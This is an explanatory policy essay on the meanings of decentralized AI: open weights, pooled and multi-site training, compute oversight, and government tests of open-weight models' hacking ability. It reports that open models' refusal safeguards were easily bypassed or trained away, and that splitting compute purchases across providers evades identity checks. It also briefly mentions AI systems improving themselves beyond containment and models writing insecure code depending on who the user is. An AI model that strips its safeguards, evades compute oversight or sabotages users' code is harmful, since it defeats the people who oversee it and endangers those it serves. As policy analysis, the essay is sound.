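# The different meanings of decentralized AI and the risks of each

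## What "decentralized AI" refers to, and the tools of oversight

Decentralized AI refers to arrangements that spread some part of artificial intelligence (the finished models, the machines or the decisions) beyond the few companies that dominate it. People use the term for four separate things: publishing a model so that anyone can download it, training a model across distant sites or many owners, renting computing power through open marketplaces, and sharing authority over how a model develops. A project can do just one of these or combine several. Each has a different effect on a government's ability to find out who is building powerful models and to intervene after a model has done harm.

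Even specialists use "decentralized" loosely. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* applies the word to a technology company that splits one training run across several data centres. Pluralis Research, a lab that opens its training runs to outside contributors, uses it for models that many participants develop, train, serve and collectively own. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about tracking decentralized training were exaggerated, because only about a dozen companies own data centres able to supply a frontier training run. Their argument is reassuring about companies with several sites, but it doesn't apply to several hundred strangers pooling gaming cards. Whether those groups are a concern depends on other factors.

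### Weights, training and data centres

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change each weight so that the model would have predicted that text a little better, and combine their results before moving on to the next batch. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pluralis-8B, one of the models classified below, has 8.6 billion weights and went through about 60,000 rounds of adjustment.

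Running a model is easier than training one. The weights stay fixed while the model takes in text and produces text. The weights are stored in a file that can be copied like any other, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or train it further, which changes its behaviour.

Frontier training happens in data centres, buildings full of specialized chips (GPUs) with the power and cooling to run them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the largest runs of that time at well above 100 megawatts, the demand of around 80,000 households. The chips sit close together because they exchange so much data. According to Pluralis Research's *Overview* of its training system, machines in a data centre exchange at least 400 gigabits per second, while contributors' internet links carry between 0.2 and 1 gigabit per second. Training over home connections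 with the usual methods would be too slow to be practical. Low-bandwidth training refers to methods in which machines exchange far less data, so that ordinary internet or long-distance links suffice.

### Four questions

Four questions sort the uses of the word: who can obtain the weights, where the training hardware stands, who supplies it, and who decides.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download, whatever its licence and however it was trained. People who download the weights get a copy of the model but no part in making the next version. Pluralis Research's *A Third Path* complains that outsiders can neither modify the training data of LLaMA, Meta's series of downloadable models, nor help develop its successor.

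Where the machines are is a separate question from who supplies them. In multi-site training, one organization trains a model across several distant data centres that it controls or rents. In pooled training, many independent owners contribute hardware to one training run over the internet, so control of the machines is spread out as well as their location. A compute marketplace, which matches hardware owners with renters, also changes who supplies the machines, but it doesn't determine whether the model is open, since a renter may be training a secret model or running a public one.

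These arrangements can also be layered. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, the lab's runs combine GPUs in people's homes, machines from the major cloud companies, and machines from small operators on GPU marketplaces. A marketplace customer who appears ordinary may therefore be passing the hardware on to a run that somebody else directs.

Governing an AI system includes choosing the data and design, admitting or refusing contributors, judging whose work counts, deciding whether to publish the result, and having the power to stop the project. Decentralized governance means sharing such decisions among many parties through votes, tokens, membership or public input. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as first steps. Both companies asked members of the public for their views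 without having to publish model weights or give up any chips.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sorted the slogan in its title, which was just as vague, into four meanings: democratising the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. Seger and colleagues note that these goals sometimes conflict, and they give governance the principal role because it is where people have to settle the trade-offs among the others. Their list sorts aims, whereas the four questions sort arrangements, so the two only partly match. Open weights serve the goal of wider use, and pooled training can serve the goal of wider development. Neither guarantees anyone a share of the profits, though Pluralis hopes to build a system that would.

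### One coordinator or many contributors

The most useful distinction within training comes from Kryś and colleagues, who complain that policy discussion often conflates distributed and decentralised training. In their terms, distributed training uses physically distant pools of computing power coordinated by a central entity, while decentralised training uses computing power from a community and has no central coordinator. They place examples on a grid by number of contributing parties and number of locations. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, represents one party in one place. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 represents one party in many places, and INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model from the startup Prime Intellect, represents many parties in many places. The cell for many parties in one place contains a question mark.

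Distributed training in this sense is multi-site training. Decentralised training is close to pooled training, but its definition requires the absence of a coordinator as well as many contributors. INTELLECT-1 had many contributors, but they came from an approved list, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a permissioned run. Kryś and colleagues write that no training protocol is fully decentralised yet, and on their conference slides they mark the absence of a coordinator as "to be achieved". It is therefore safer to use "pooled training" to mean only that many owners supply the hardware, and to treat coordination as part of the question of who decides.

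Central coordination can remain in two ways even when many different people own the hardware. Kryś and colleagues call it algorithmic centralisation when all the machines synchronize the model through a single server, and operational centralisation when an organization assigns tasks, monitors the machines and manages resources. A true peer-to-peer network has neither. Its machines start and coordinate the work among themselves and check one another's contributions by cryptographic proof. A synchronizing server or managing organization is a control point, meaning a component or party that can halt or alter a system or exclude others from it. An authority with an order to serve needs a control point.

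### Five models classified

The table gives the answers for five models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025, and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, the same year. INTELLECT-3 is a later Prime Intellect model. Covenant-72B is from Covenant AI, and Pluralis-8B is from Pluralis Research. Hardware that an organization rents counts as its own supply.

| Model | Who can obtain the weights | Where the training hardware stood | Who supplied it | Who decided |
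|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Several data centres | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Anyone | Unclear | Z.ai | Z.ai |
| INTELLECT-3 | Anyone | Data-centre hardware | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect, starting from Z.ai's model |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone | Many sites, over the internet | Anyone with at least eight top-end GPUs | Covenant AI; a validator chose whose updates counted |
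| Pluralis-8B | Each contributor, one part; Pluralis, every part | Many sites, over the internet | Outside contributors and Pluralis | Pluralis |

GPT-4.5 is decentralized only in that it was trained at several sites. The evidence for this is a remark in OpenAI's launch video, which Kryś and colleagues cite, and the distances between the sites are not public. OpenAI controlled everything else, including the risk scale, the scoring and the release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the company may deploy a model only if its risk score, after safety measures, is "medium" or lower. GPT-4.5 scored medium on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

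INTELLECT-3 is the reverse case, and it shows why a model shouldn't be judged by its maker's reputation. Prime Intellect is known for pooled training, but *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-centre run by one company on up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips. The team had to rework one step of the method because the first version congested InfiniBand, the fast cabling that links machines inside data centres. Yet anyone can download the finished model, which Prime Intellect built from a base model that Z.ai had published. INTELLECT-3 therefore carries the risks of open weights in full, but not those of untraceable training hardware.

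Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both relied on pooled training, and both teams call their runs permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol can join without being on an approved list. They differ in how they handle the weights. Covenant AI published its checkpoints, the saved states of the model, under an Apache licence, which allows almost any use. Pluralis split its model into seven consecutive parts and gave each contributor's machine a copy of one. Avraham and colleagues present it as an advantage that no single party ever holds the whole model. This is true of outside contributors, but Pluralis ran machines in all seven parts and saved checkpoints from them, so it could have assembled the whole model. A planned extension would prevent anyone from extracting the weights from a machine, so that the model's value stays with the network that made it. If it succeeded, nobody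 could download the model, which is incompatible with open weights.

The last column hardly varies. Lidin and colleagues describe a validator, a program that scores contributors' updates and selects which ones enter the model each round, and their run used the Bittensor blockchain to coordinate participants. But the team chose the data and the design, and changed the learning schedule partway through when fewer contributors turned up than planned. At Pluralis, a single admission service decided which machines could join and issued them short-lived credentials, so the company could remove a machine by declining to renew its credentials. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized". Outsiders could supply hardware to both projects but gained little say in either. By contrast, outsiders had some say in the public consultations at Meta and Anthropic, but supplied no hardware.

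The answers do vary independently, so a danger shown for one form of decentralized AI has to be shown separately for another. Evidence that people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model doesn't apply to GPT-4.5, regardless of how many buildings OpenAI used to train it. Similarly, the difficulty of finding scattered machines doesn't make INTELLECT-3 hard to trace.

### The tools of oversight and what they rely on

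Governments are considering four main oversight tools. Monitoring computing power, or "compute", means tracking who holds or uses large amounts of AI hardware, and for what. Customer identity checks, often called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, require providers of computing power to verify who is renting it. Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training, publishing or deploying a model. Incident response means detecting harm, stopping it, correcting the model and tracing the cause.

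Three of the four lean heavily on hardware, and incident response does so in part. The standard account of why hardware is a good thing to lean on comes from Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, who name four properties:

- Compute is *detectable*, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.
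- It is *excludable*. Chips are physical goods, so a seller or a government can withhold them or take them away; with data, algorithms and finished models this is much harder.
- It is *quantifiable*, since an inspector can count chips and measure how many operations they perform.
- Its supply is *concentrated*: a handful of firms, at some steps only one, design the chips, build the machines that make them, and manufacture them.

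Compute monitoring relies mainly on detectability. It also relies on concentration, which keeps the list of firms to watch short, and on quantifiability, which lets the monitor identify the users large enough to matter. Multi-site training makes each site smaller without adding owners, so it weakens detectability but not the other two. Pooled training also adds owners, so it weakens concentration too.

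Customer identity checks depend on concentration, because a rule is practicable for a few large cloud companies but not for everyone who owns a GPU. They also depend on excludability, because knowing a customer's name is of little use to a provider that cannot refuse service. Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to direct buyers of large amounts of capacity and use information that providers already have, such as the type of chip, the hours of use and how the chips are connected. They add that a provider can often tell training a model from running one without reading the customer's data. Machines that serve users need constant internet traffic, while training machines typically read data stored locally. Pooled training probably makes this distinction harder to detect, because its machines send updates over the internet during training. A customer can also split one job among several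 providers so that it buys only a small amount from each. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and low-bandwidth methods make it easier.

Licensing depends most on quantifiability, because a law has to distinguish developers who must apply from those who need not. Several regimes do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Detectability helps officials find developers who should have applied but did not, and excludability helps them enforce the refusal of a licence. Licensing also requires someone to act as the applicant. There was an obvious applicant for Pluralis-8B, but a fully peer-to-peer run, if anybody achieves one, would leave officials choosing among hundreds of contributors, none of whom controls the outcome.

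Incident response relies on excludability, and the difference between hardware and weights matters most here. A company that serves a model from its own machines can switch it off or correct it for everyone at once, but it cannot do that to copies on other people's disks. Even after the weights are published, running a large model for many users takes specialized hardware, most of it in central clusters and too expensive for most people. Kryś and colleagues regard access to that hardware as a point where governments can still intervene. Restricting that access would not stop someone who needs only a single copy on a single machine.

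The four properties would have limits even without decentralization. Better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and some specialized models never required much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Heim and colleagues accept both points and conclude that compute governance suits the risks of a small number of very large models. They also warn that compute governance can infringe on civil liberties and entrench those already in power, and they note that several co-authors of the full study worked at OpenAI. That is a reason to be suspicious of the recommendations more than of the four properties, which anyone can check against the chip trade.

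### Why people want decentralization

The most common reason for decentralizing AI is concern about who holds power over it. Fortune (2025) describes founders from the cryptocurrency world, whose technology rests on the ideal of decentralization, as troubled that only wealthy firms can compete in AI. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and whole nations from economic and political disempowerment. But they doubt that the leading companies will lose their lead, since a large company can adopt any training method that works for a crowd. The startups that argue for decentralized training also have a product to sell. By Kryś and colleagues' count, startups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025.

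Privacy is a less prominent argument for decentralized AI, and perhaps a better one. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't have to send their questions to anyone. Decentralized training could let owners of sensitive records, such as conversations, car telemetry or CCTV footage, train a model on those records without giving them to a central company. The data could also stay in its own country, which might make international projects easier to agree on.

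Decentralized training can make participation cheaper, but it doesn't always. Pluralis Research points out that an idle gaming GPU costs nothing extra to use except electricity, and that many university departments own old machines that could join in. Participants in Covenant-72B, however, were each expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so anyone was free to take part but few could afford to. The economic motive for multi-site training has little to do with spreading access. Experts quoted by Transformer expected frontier runs to need five gigawatts by 2030, enough for New York City, and that much power is easier to find in several places than in one.

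Decentralization can also make training more resilient, because a run on many independent machines can survive the loss of some of them, whether to a broken cable or a bankrupt supplier. Pluralis Research also designs for political interruption. If a jurisdiction revoked cloud contracts at short notice, training should continue at reduced speed. An official who revoked those contracts to stop the run would see the same feature as a loss of excludability.

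## Tests of open-weight models: capability, safeguards and misuse

Open weights are the easiest form of decentralized AI to test because anyone can download a model and run it. The results apply to any model with published weights, whether one company trained it in a single building or many participants trained it over the internet.

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, September 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable ones. GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, and Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on an earlier Z.ai model. Kimi K3 comes from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, which introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and promised its weights by 4 November.

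### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind. AISI gets this figure by finding the closed model that an open model roughly equals in its tests, then counting the months between their release dates.

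Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 need at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

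AISI also runs longer tests on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. Even so, the gap has narrowed. Open models from January to September 2025 trailed by six to ten months.

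An open model could be only a few months behind the best closed models and still be much weaker, because ability can rise sharply in that time. The closed models that GLM-5.2 equalled all came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen.

Kimi K3 was in that position in July. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it jointly and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked each model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder. The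 US models ran code of their own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the most capable closed models.

GLM-5.3 closed much of this gap within weeks. In mid-August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then tested the model, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) judged that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports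 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3's open weights from late August, so on this measure the lag is still between four and five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open models, but it gains nothing by admitting that a free model nearly equals its own. CAISI separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

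Estimates for general ability are similar. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an earlier publication, used outside data and estimated the general gap at four to eight months. These averages over many skills don't give a lag for biology, and AISI warns that its cyber result can't be used to infer anything about other abilities.

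| Test | Open model | Closed model of similar ability | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Building exploits, Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 |
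| Overall ability, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |

### How well safeguards hold

The developer of a closed model can use refusal training, which changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. The developer can also add safeguards outside the model, by screening questions with software, monitoring for abuse and closing accounts. AISI points out that these outside safeguards require control over access, so a developer who publishes the weights can't impose them on copies that other people run. The only protections left in those copies are the refusal training and any gaps in what the model learned.

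In government tests, the refusals of leading open models had little effect, even though the testers had not altered the models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined tasks, mostly ones involving reverse engineering, but AISI's testers got past these refusals easily. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, although Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights to strengthen its safety controls. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The comparison is probably between a model with only refusal training and models that also have screening around them. If so, it shows what an attacker would face in practice, but not which company trains its models better.

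People who have the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of altered versions are available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and that making one takes little expertise or money. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. The number of altered versions shows that the practice is routine, but it doesn't measure how many users mean harm, because a security researcher may have the same reason as an attacker to want a model that doesn't refuse.

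Filtering dangerous material out of the training data should last longer than safeguards added after training, because a later user has to add the missing knowledge rather than recover it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons, then trying to put the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times what earlier protections had survived, and filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the question. They were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and filtering would probably work less well against hacking, since much of the knowledge it requires is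 ordinary programming.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, welcomed the company's frank account of how it measured and cut the model's ability to write working exploits, but noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out. Even if the cut proves durable, its benefit is limited because attackers can still use the older Kimi K3. That model has the same base as K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot had already published its weights, as TechInformed confirms.

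### Evidence of misuse

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model carry out an attack step by step. Security teams use them to test defences, but attackers now use them too. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation for the low cost of the attacks: the frameworks are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to models that attackers could not otherwise use or would have to pay more for. Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

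That explanation is poor evidence about open weights because Martin does not say how many attackers ran an open model and how many bought resold access. The NCSC compared attackers who had the frameworks with human attackers who did not, so the advantage it describes combines the effect of the framework with that of the model inside it. To measure how much open weights contributed, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used and what that attacker would have done without it.

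The timing doesn't settle the question either. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 shortly before the rise began, but the spread of the six frameworks the NCSC named could equally explain it. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders may be noticing a larger share of the attacks that use them. Only three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts saw far more flaws coming to light but no matching increase in exploitation.

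Blanco reports Nathan Lambert's view that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and has long been sceptical of warnings about open models, though Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that the case over hacking was more nuanced than earlier ones. His observation counts against any prediction of immediate disaster. It is much weaker evidence that the model is harmless, because a model running on an attacker's own machine leaves no record with any company, and investigators may never learn which model was used.

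The evidence that openness itself matters is clearer for another crime, the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet. The foundation has observed that people who make these images keep choosing open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where there is almost no chance of moderation or detection. They could not avoid monitoring in this way on a closed service that screens its users.

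### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer publishes a model minus the expected harm if it doesn't. The second quantity is never zero, because attackers would still have closed models, older open models and ordinary hacking tools. The estimate depends heavily on which of these one compares the model with.

Compared with closed models, an open model adds little ability but is much more likely to comply with malicious requests. On the figures that Blanco reports, GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent. If GLM-5.3's safeguards fail between 64 and 100 percent of the time, a malicious user could expect success in roughly 8 to 12 percent of attempts. The same user would get close to nothing from a closed model whose safeguards held. This is only a rough illustration, because it multiplies rates from different tests. Still, the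 risk that an open model adds depends heavily on how well closed models' safeguards work. If attackers can easily get past them, publishing an open model of equal ability adds little risk. The NCSC's mention of illegal resellers suggests that users can get around account bans, although the developer may still screen requests from resold accounts.

Each new release looks modest when compared with older open models. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by eight percentage points at writing exploits and by six steps on the simulated network, and Moonshot could fairly have argued that it was adding only that much to what attackers already had. But every later developer can make the same argument about the previous model. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible test for a single release but a poor one for a policy of always releasing, since many small additions can amount to a large one.

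Compared with a human attacker using conventional tools, these AI agents differed in speed, persistence and cost. The NCSC said that the tools the agents use gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. According to AISI's figures, a full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro is a weaker attacker, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus. Open weights are only part of the reason for the low price. They let any company with servers offer the model, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) argues that this competition pushes prices towards the bare cost of computing.

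The lag also affects marginal risk, because it gives defenders time to use a capability before attackers get it without safeguards. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 was presumably less dangerous in August than it would have been in April, when fewer of those flaws had been found. But a flaw stays dangerous until the owner of each affected system installs the repair. Software companies also can't fix some of the weaknesses that the NCSC says attackers now find in minutes, such as a customer's forgotten key or unprotected connection to a service. A head start of a few months therefore helps more against sophisticated attacks on well-run systems than against the crude attacks the NCSC has reported.

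On this evidence, Kimi K3 probably added little risk in July, because attackers could already download GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 added more risk, since it was almost as capable as Mythos Preview and had weak safeguards, but nobody has measured how much harm followed.

### The case for and against publishing weights

AISI warns about open weights but also sets out much of the case for them. An organization that runs an open model can keep its data private and adapt the model to its own work, and the developer can't withdraw the model or change it without warning. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's skills can help defenders as well as attackers. This help matters most to defenders whom closed-model companies haven't selected for early access, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software.

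Outside scrutiny is a weaker argument for open weights than it may seem, at least for governments. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and they tested the American closed models with the safeguards switched off. Independent researchers rarely get such access, so open weights may be their only way to examine a powerful model closely.

Elizabeth Seger, whose four meanings of "democratising AI" appeared earlier, is now at the Tony Blair Institute. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), she calls preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Governments have a similar worry about each other's control of AI. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, a US order took some American frontier models offline for about eighteen days after a report that users could turn them into unrestricted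 hacking tools. The newsletter argues that this gave every ally a concrete reason to doubt whether it was safe to build on American AI. A country with its own copy of a model doesn't face the risk of being cut off in this way.

According to the Manhattan Institute, the Chinese models tested independently were much easier than American ones to hijack or talk out of their safeguards, and several write less secure code depending on who the user is. Hedlin concludes that the United States should fund safer American open models, because Chinese ones will spread whether or not it bans its companies from publishing weights.

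The case against releasing a model's weights starts with the developer's loss of control over how the model is used. Anthropic screens questions to Claude for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can close a user's account. A developer can do neither when people run a model on their own computers, and AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". OpenAI and Anthropic also limit access to their most capable hacking models by requiring organizations to register first, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer can't keep a register of users for a model that anyone can download, however careful it is in other ways.

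These benefits and dangers don't all apply to the same models. A family that wants to keep its questions private can use a small model that isn't very good at hacking. A government that wants independence from American companies needs a model close to the frontier, and so does a researcher studying how the most advanced models fail. The hardest choices therefore concern a few large models. The companies that make those models decide for themselves, because developers have no shared standard for when to publish.

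People on both sides of the debate have commercial interests in it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, which run on the chips his company sells. Dario Amodei, who urges caution, is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells a closed model. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who claims that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months.

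*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors until nobody can contain them. Danielms, who discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models, wants governments to stop frontier development and says that this doesn't require a ban on open weights. Danielms argues that present open models aren't intelligent enough to improve themselves and can't work alone for long enough, and that smaller labs lack the computing power to use them for this. The models that frontier companies keep for internal use are even further ahead of open models than the ones they release, and danielms thinks that gap is probably widening. The lags in the table don't include this gap, since they compare open models only with closed ones that outsiders could test.

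The author's employer has an obvious stake in the conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that stake. The argument ranks one danger above another, and someone could accept the ranking and still want to keep strong hacking tools away from criminals. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* declares itself neutral but reaches a similar position. It argues that if the closed models are under control, a lead of about six months gives their developers time to warn everyone and prepare. Both arguments depend on the lead lasting. AISI's figures for the lead in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, which is a reason to doubt that it will.

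### The hardware needed to run a large model

A person may be able to download Kimi K3 but not run it. Maier gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight takes up half a byte, already a compact format, the model occupies 1.4 terabytes. The weights alone would fill ten data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, or 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Kimi K3 uses only some of its weights for each token, which reduces computation, but the machine still needs the rest to be quickly accessible. Serving many users at once takes even more memory, because the system has to keep track of every conversation.

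Most people who want to use such a model will therefore rent access to it. The Manhattan Institute names Together AI and Fireworks among the specialist companies that run open models for customers. Like closed developers, these companies can keep records, screen requests and close accounts. For the largest open models, whoever owns the hardware gains some of the control that the developer gave up, and an authority can still approach that owner. However, hosts and hardware marketplaces may or may not check their customers.

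This control does not cover smaller models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, which would fit on two H200s at half a byte per weight, and Hedlin notes that some open models can run on a personal device. Even the large models are cheap to use on a small scale. AISI's full-length attempts at breaking into a simulated company cost less than $50 with either of the open models it tested. Heim and colleagues would limit customer identity checks to far larger purchases.

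## Experiments in training models over slow connections

A model whose weights anyone can download need not be trained in a single data centre. Since at least 2020, researchers have been testing ways to train models across machines connected only by slow links. Small tests that change one thing at a time show the drawbacks of each method. Large runs show that the methods can work outside a laboratory, but the teams behind them rarely had a conventional run for comparison.

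### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The usual way to split training across machines is data parallelism. Each machine, or group of machines joined by fast connections, holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and strength of the change each weight needs. The machines average their gradients and all apply the same average, so their copies stay identical. At every step they have to exchange one number for every weight in the model, and none can start the next batch until the exchange is finished.

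Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion weights, so its gradient takes up 34 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. The standard averaging procedure moves about twice that amount over each machine's link. This takes about a second and a half at 400 gigabits per second, a data-centre speed, and two and a half hours at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. At the home speed, the exchanges alone would have taken 17 years over the run's 60,000 steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the same calculation to DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion weights, and gets eight days per step and about 5,000 years in all.

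The other difficulty is waiting, because one slow or broken machine holds up all the rest. This happens often even in well-run data centres. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta owned the machines, so it could swap a faulty one and restart from the last saved state. A project that borrows strangers' computers loses machines every few minutes, and would spend most of its time restarting if it did the same.

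### Synchronizing less often

Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in 2023. Most later methods build on it. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, called H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result, called a pseudo-gradient, is the accumulated change from all H steps with the sign reversed.
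4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients, apply the average to the starting weights, and begin the next round from the result.

If H, the number of training steps between exchanges, is 100, the sites communicate a hundredth as often as they would if they exchanged updates after every step. Epoch AI reports that raising H to as much as 500 caused only a small loss of quality. Each exchange still sends the full list of weight changes at once, so DiLoCo lowers the total traffic but not the peak. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. According to Epoch AI, this and coarser rounding of the numbers together cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100.

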